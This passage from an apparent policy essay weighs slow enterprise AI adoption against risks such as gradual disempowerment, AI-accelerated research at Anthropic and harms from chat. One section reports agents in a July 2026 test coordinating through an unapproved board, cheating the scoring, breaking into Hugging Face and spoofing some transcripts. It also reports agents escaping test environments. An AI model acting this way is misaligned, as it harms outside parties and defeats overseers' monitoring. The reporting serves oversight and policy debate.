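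There may be less warning than that suggests. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to replace those skills, so a law firm might stop training juniors years before AI can do a senior lawyer's job. In their simple model, wages rise while automation spreads and collapse shortly before it is complete, so anyone watching wages for signs of trouble would see none until very late. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related pattern, in which small disruptions weaken a society's resilience until one event sets off a catastrophe.

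Kulveit and colleagues give no date of their own, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of human extinction through a gradual handover to AI at 50%, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgement, and it assumes very capable AI arrives soon. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in general for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Voters who had lost their jobs might well interrupt that progress.

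Shared failures could come sooner than lost influence, because they need only one sector to rely on the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year that their system for sorting referrals fails badly. If the systems are independent, about one fails in a typical year, and neighbouring hospitals take the patients. If all 100 hospitals use the same model with the same flaw, their systems all fail together about once in 100 years. The average number of failures is the same, but no neighbouring hospital can take the patients. Software is probably the first industry to face this risk, since so many programmers already use agents from a few companies.

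### AI companies that use AI to build AI

Diffusion is slow largely because thousands of organisations have to change how they work. An AI company only has to change itself, and it has the newest models and a strong reason to use them. If those models speed up the development of their successors, everyone else has less time to prepare. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet develop its own successor without people. It says that reaching that point isn't inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for.

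In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that AI "leads" when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Claude also worked with people on more than 90% of the research but wasn't fully autonomous in any part of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

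KSL gives the share of work led by Claude as 1% in March, and it rose to 26% in five months. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, that means the odds doubled about once a month. At that pace, Claude would lead half of the work by early October and 90% by January 2027. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, extrapolated the same data and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Both projections are uncertain, and they could be much too early if researchers handed over the easiest quarter of their work first.

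Having AI lead more of the work doesn't necessarily make it go faster. METR tested for a speedup directly, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

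On those numbers, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That roughly matches the company's statement in August that research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers. METR found, according to Globaia, that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

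Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The assessment is still better evidence than Anthropic's own risk report from February. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and concluded that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

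METR assessed only one company, and others may be moving more slowly. But if its central estimate is right and the pace holds, a regulator that takes two years to write rules will face models that would have taken four years to develop at the old pace. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast as before, the figure is nearly three years. This calculation doesn't depend on how many insurers have connected AI to their claims files.

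### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can do harm outside the company that runs them, even if no one else has adopted them. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

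About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through an unapproved message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took less than four hours to find a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack, and that their main motive seems to have been to understand how the scoring worked.

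Hugging Face hadn't asked these agents to do anything. The incident required only one company's computers and a badly contained test. The problem also isn't limited to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

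People who want to misuse AI don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it either, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explain that their argument from slow diffusion covers jobs but not misuse. For misuse, they argue instead that society can make itself more resilient, for instance by paying experts to find security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

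Slow diffusion may make misuse worse. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that are poorly defended now, and they say that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A hospital that needs five years to adopt an AI scheduling system may be just as slow to adopt AI that finds holes in its network, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

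### Harms that come with chat

Chat poses risks even without integration, and more than a billion people are already exposed to them. The harm to employers comes mainly through shadow use. Workers at most of the companies in the MIT study reported such use. An employee who pastes a client's contract into a personal account has sent it outside the firm's control, and the firm may never find out. In 2023 Samsung banned staff from using chatbots after engineers uploaded internal code to ChatGPT, Bloomberg reported. An approved system with proper access controls would reduce this risk, so more integration could make a firm safer.

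Bad advice matters because so many people ask AI for advice. In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day, and about half of them asked for information or advice. If one answer in 10,000 were seriously wrong and the person acted on it, that would be more than 100,000 harmful answers a day. This rate is hypothetical, but the Kenyan trial gives some evidence of harm, because struggling business owners did worse with an AI adviser than without one.

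Researchers found that people handed Claude consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations in its chat product and Claude Code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). The share in chat alone may be lower, since people use Claude Code mostly to delegate.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At today's 1.2 billion weekly users, that rate would mean 1.8 million people. In a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran that year with nearly 1,000 participants, the heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The trial didn't control how long people chatted, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

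Emotional reliance also connects chat to gradual disempowerment, the largest of the slow risks. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over culture partly because AI offers endless patience and affection, and they point to people who already describe AI models as close friends. If they are right, part of gradual disempowerment could happen through ordinary chat, well before most firms have integrated AI.

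### Does "mostly chat" mean there is time?

Some dangers grow with average use of AI across the economy. Mass unemployment caused by AI, or a civil service that can't function without it, would require a great many organisations to change first. Evidence that most organisations use AI lightly is therefore a good reason to think these dangers aren't imminent.

Even if most AI use is chat, risks from deep integration may not be far off, because a few users can matter more than the average. If 10,000 firms only chat and five laboratories run their research through agents, a survey of firms will correctly find that almost all use is chat but miss the five laboratories that determine how capable the next models are. A larger share of chat in AI use also means more harm from chat itself now.

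Slow diffusion gives people time to prepare for these risks, but they have to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour resilience over restrictions on AI companies, call governments' record on building resilience underwhelming. Ten years of slow diffusion would do little to protect a power grid if its operator spent nine of those years waiting for funds.

### What would give warning

Counting how many people and firms use AI would help us foresee few of these risks. It would be more useful to know what agents are allowed to do, how much of their work anyone checks, and how much AI companies rely on them.

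| Indicator | Recent figure | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions granted to agents | In a given week, 9% of active users at typical firms used a plugin, against 95% at OpenAI | A plugin may only read files, or it may also send, pay and delete |
| Actions nobody reviews | Anthropic screens every agent action on its main internal platform and blocks about one in 47,000 | Few blocks could mean well-behaved agents or weak screening |
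| AI's share of AI research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's in August 2026 | Anthropic's own models gave the ratings |

The large business surveys don't seem to cover what AI systems are permitted to do, although permissions are the easiest thing to ask about. The Census Bureau could ask firms whether any AI system can make a payment or change a customer's record without a person's approval. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measures, including how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and what share of major corporate decisions they make. A rise in these measures would be an earlier sign of lost human influence than a fall in wages.

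It matters whether people or software review the agents' actions. KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's platform at any one time in August, and that the screening covered more than a billion decisions that month. If a person spent ten seconds on each decision, the company would need over 17,000 full-time reviewers. Software must therefore do nearly all of the screening, so a 100% review rate is little evidence of human control. Even at a rate of one block per 47,000 decisions, the screening blocks about 21,000 actions a month.

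Records can also be false. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined after the Hugging Face break-in had been spoofed. An indicator based on logs that agents can alter would fail when people needed it, so the logs have to be kept where agents can't reach them.

Anthropic also suggests tracking computing power inside the laboratories, because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs. By its own count, safety took up roughly 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to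 solve problems and write code. A company could stay under such a limit and still produce a much more capable agent.

### A waiting period

One policy would make AI laboratories wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would also include risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

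A wait would slow research less than it sounds, because staff could keep using the previous model. Suppose a company gets a stronger model every 120 days, the old one makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. A 14-day wait would then reduce progress in each cycle by about 2%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it by 10% to 15%. The main benefit would be more time to examine a model before staff use it to develop the next one. Two weeks is a short time for that, given that METR needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's research.

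Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had responded to Amodei's first essay in September by asking whether the industry should police itself when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race.

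Karpf's objection is weaker against a law than against a voluntary promise, if legislators set the length of the wait and someone outside the companies enforces it. But a waiting period wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Those agents broke in while taking a test, not while building a new model, and a laboratory would be testing its newest model during the wait.
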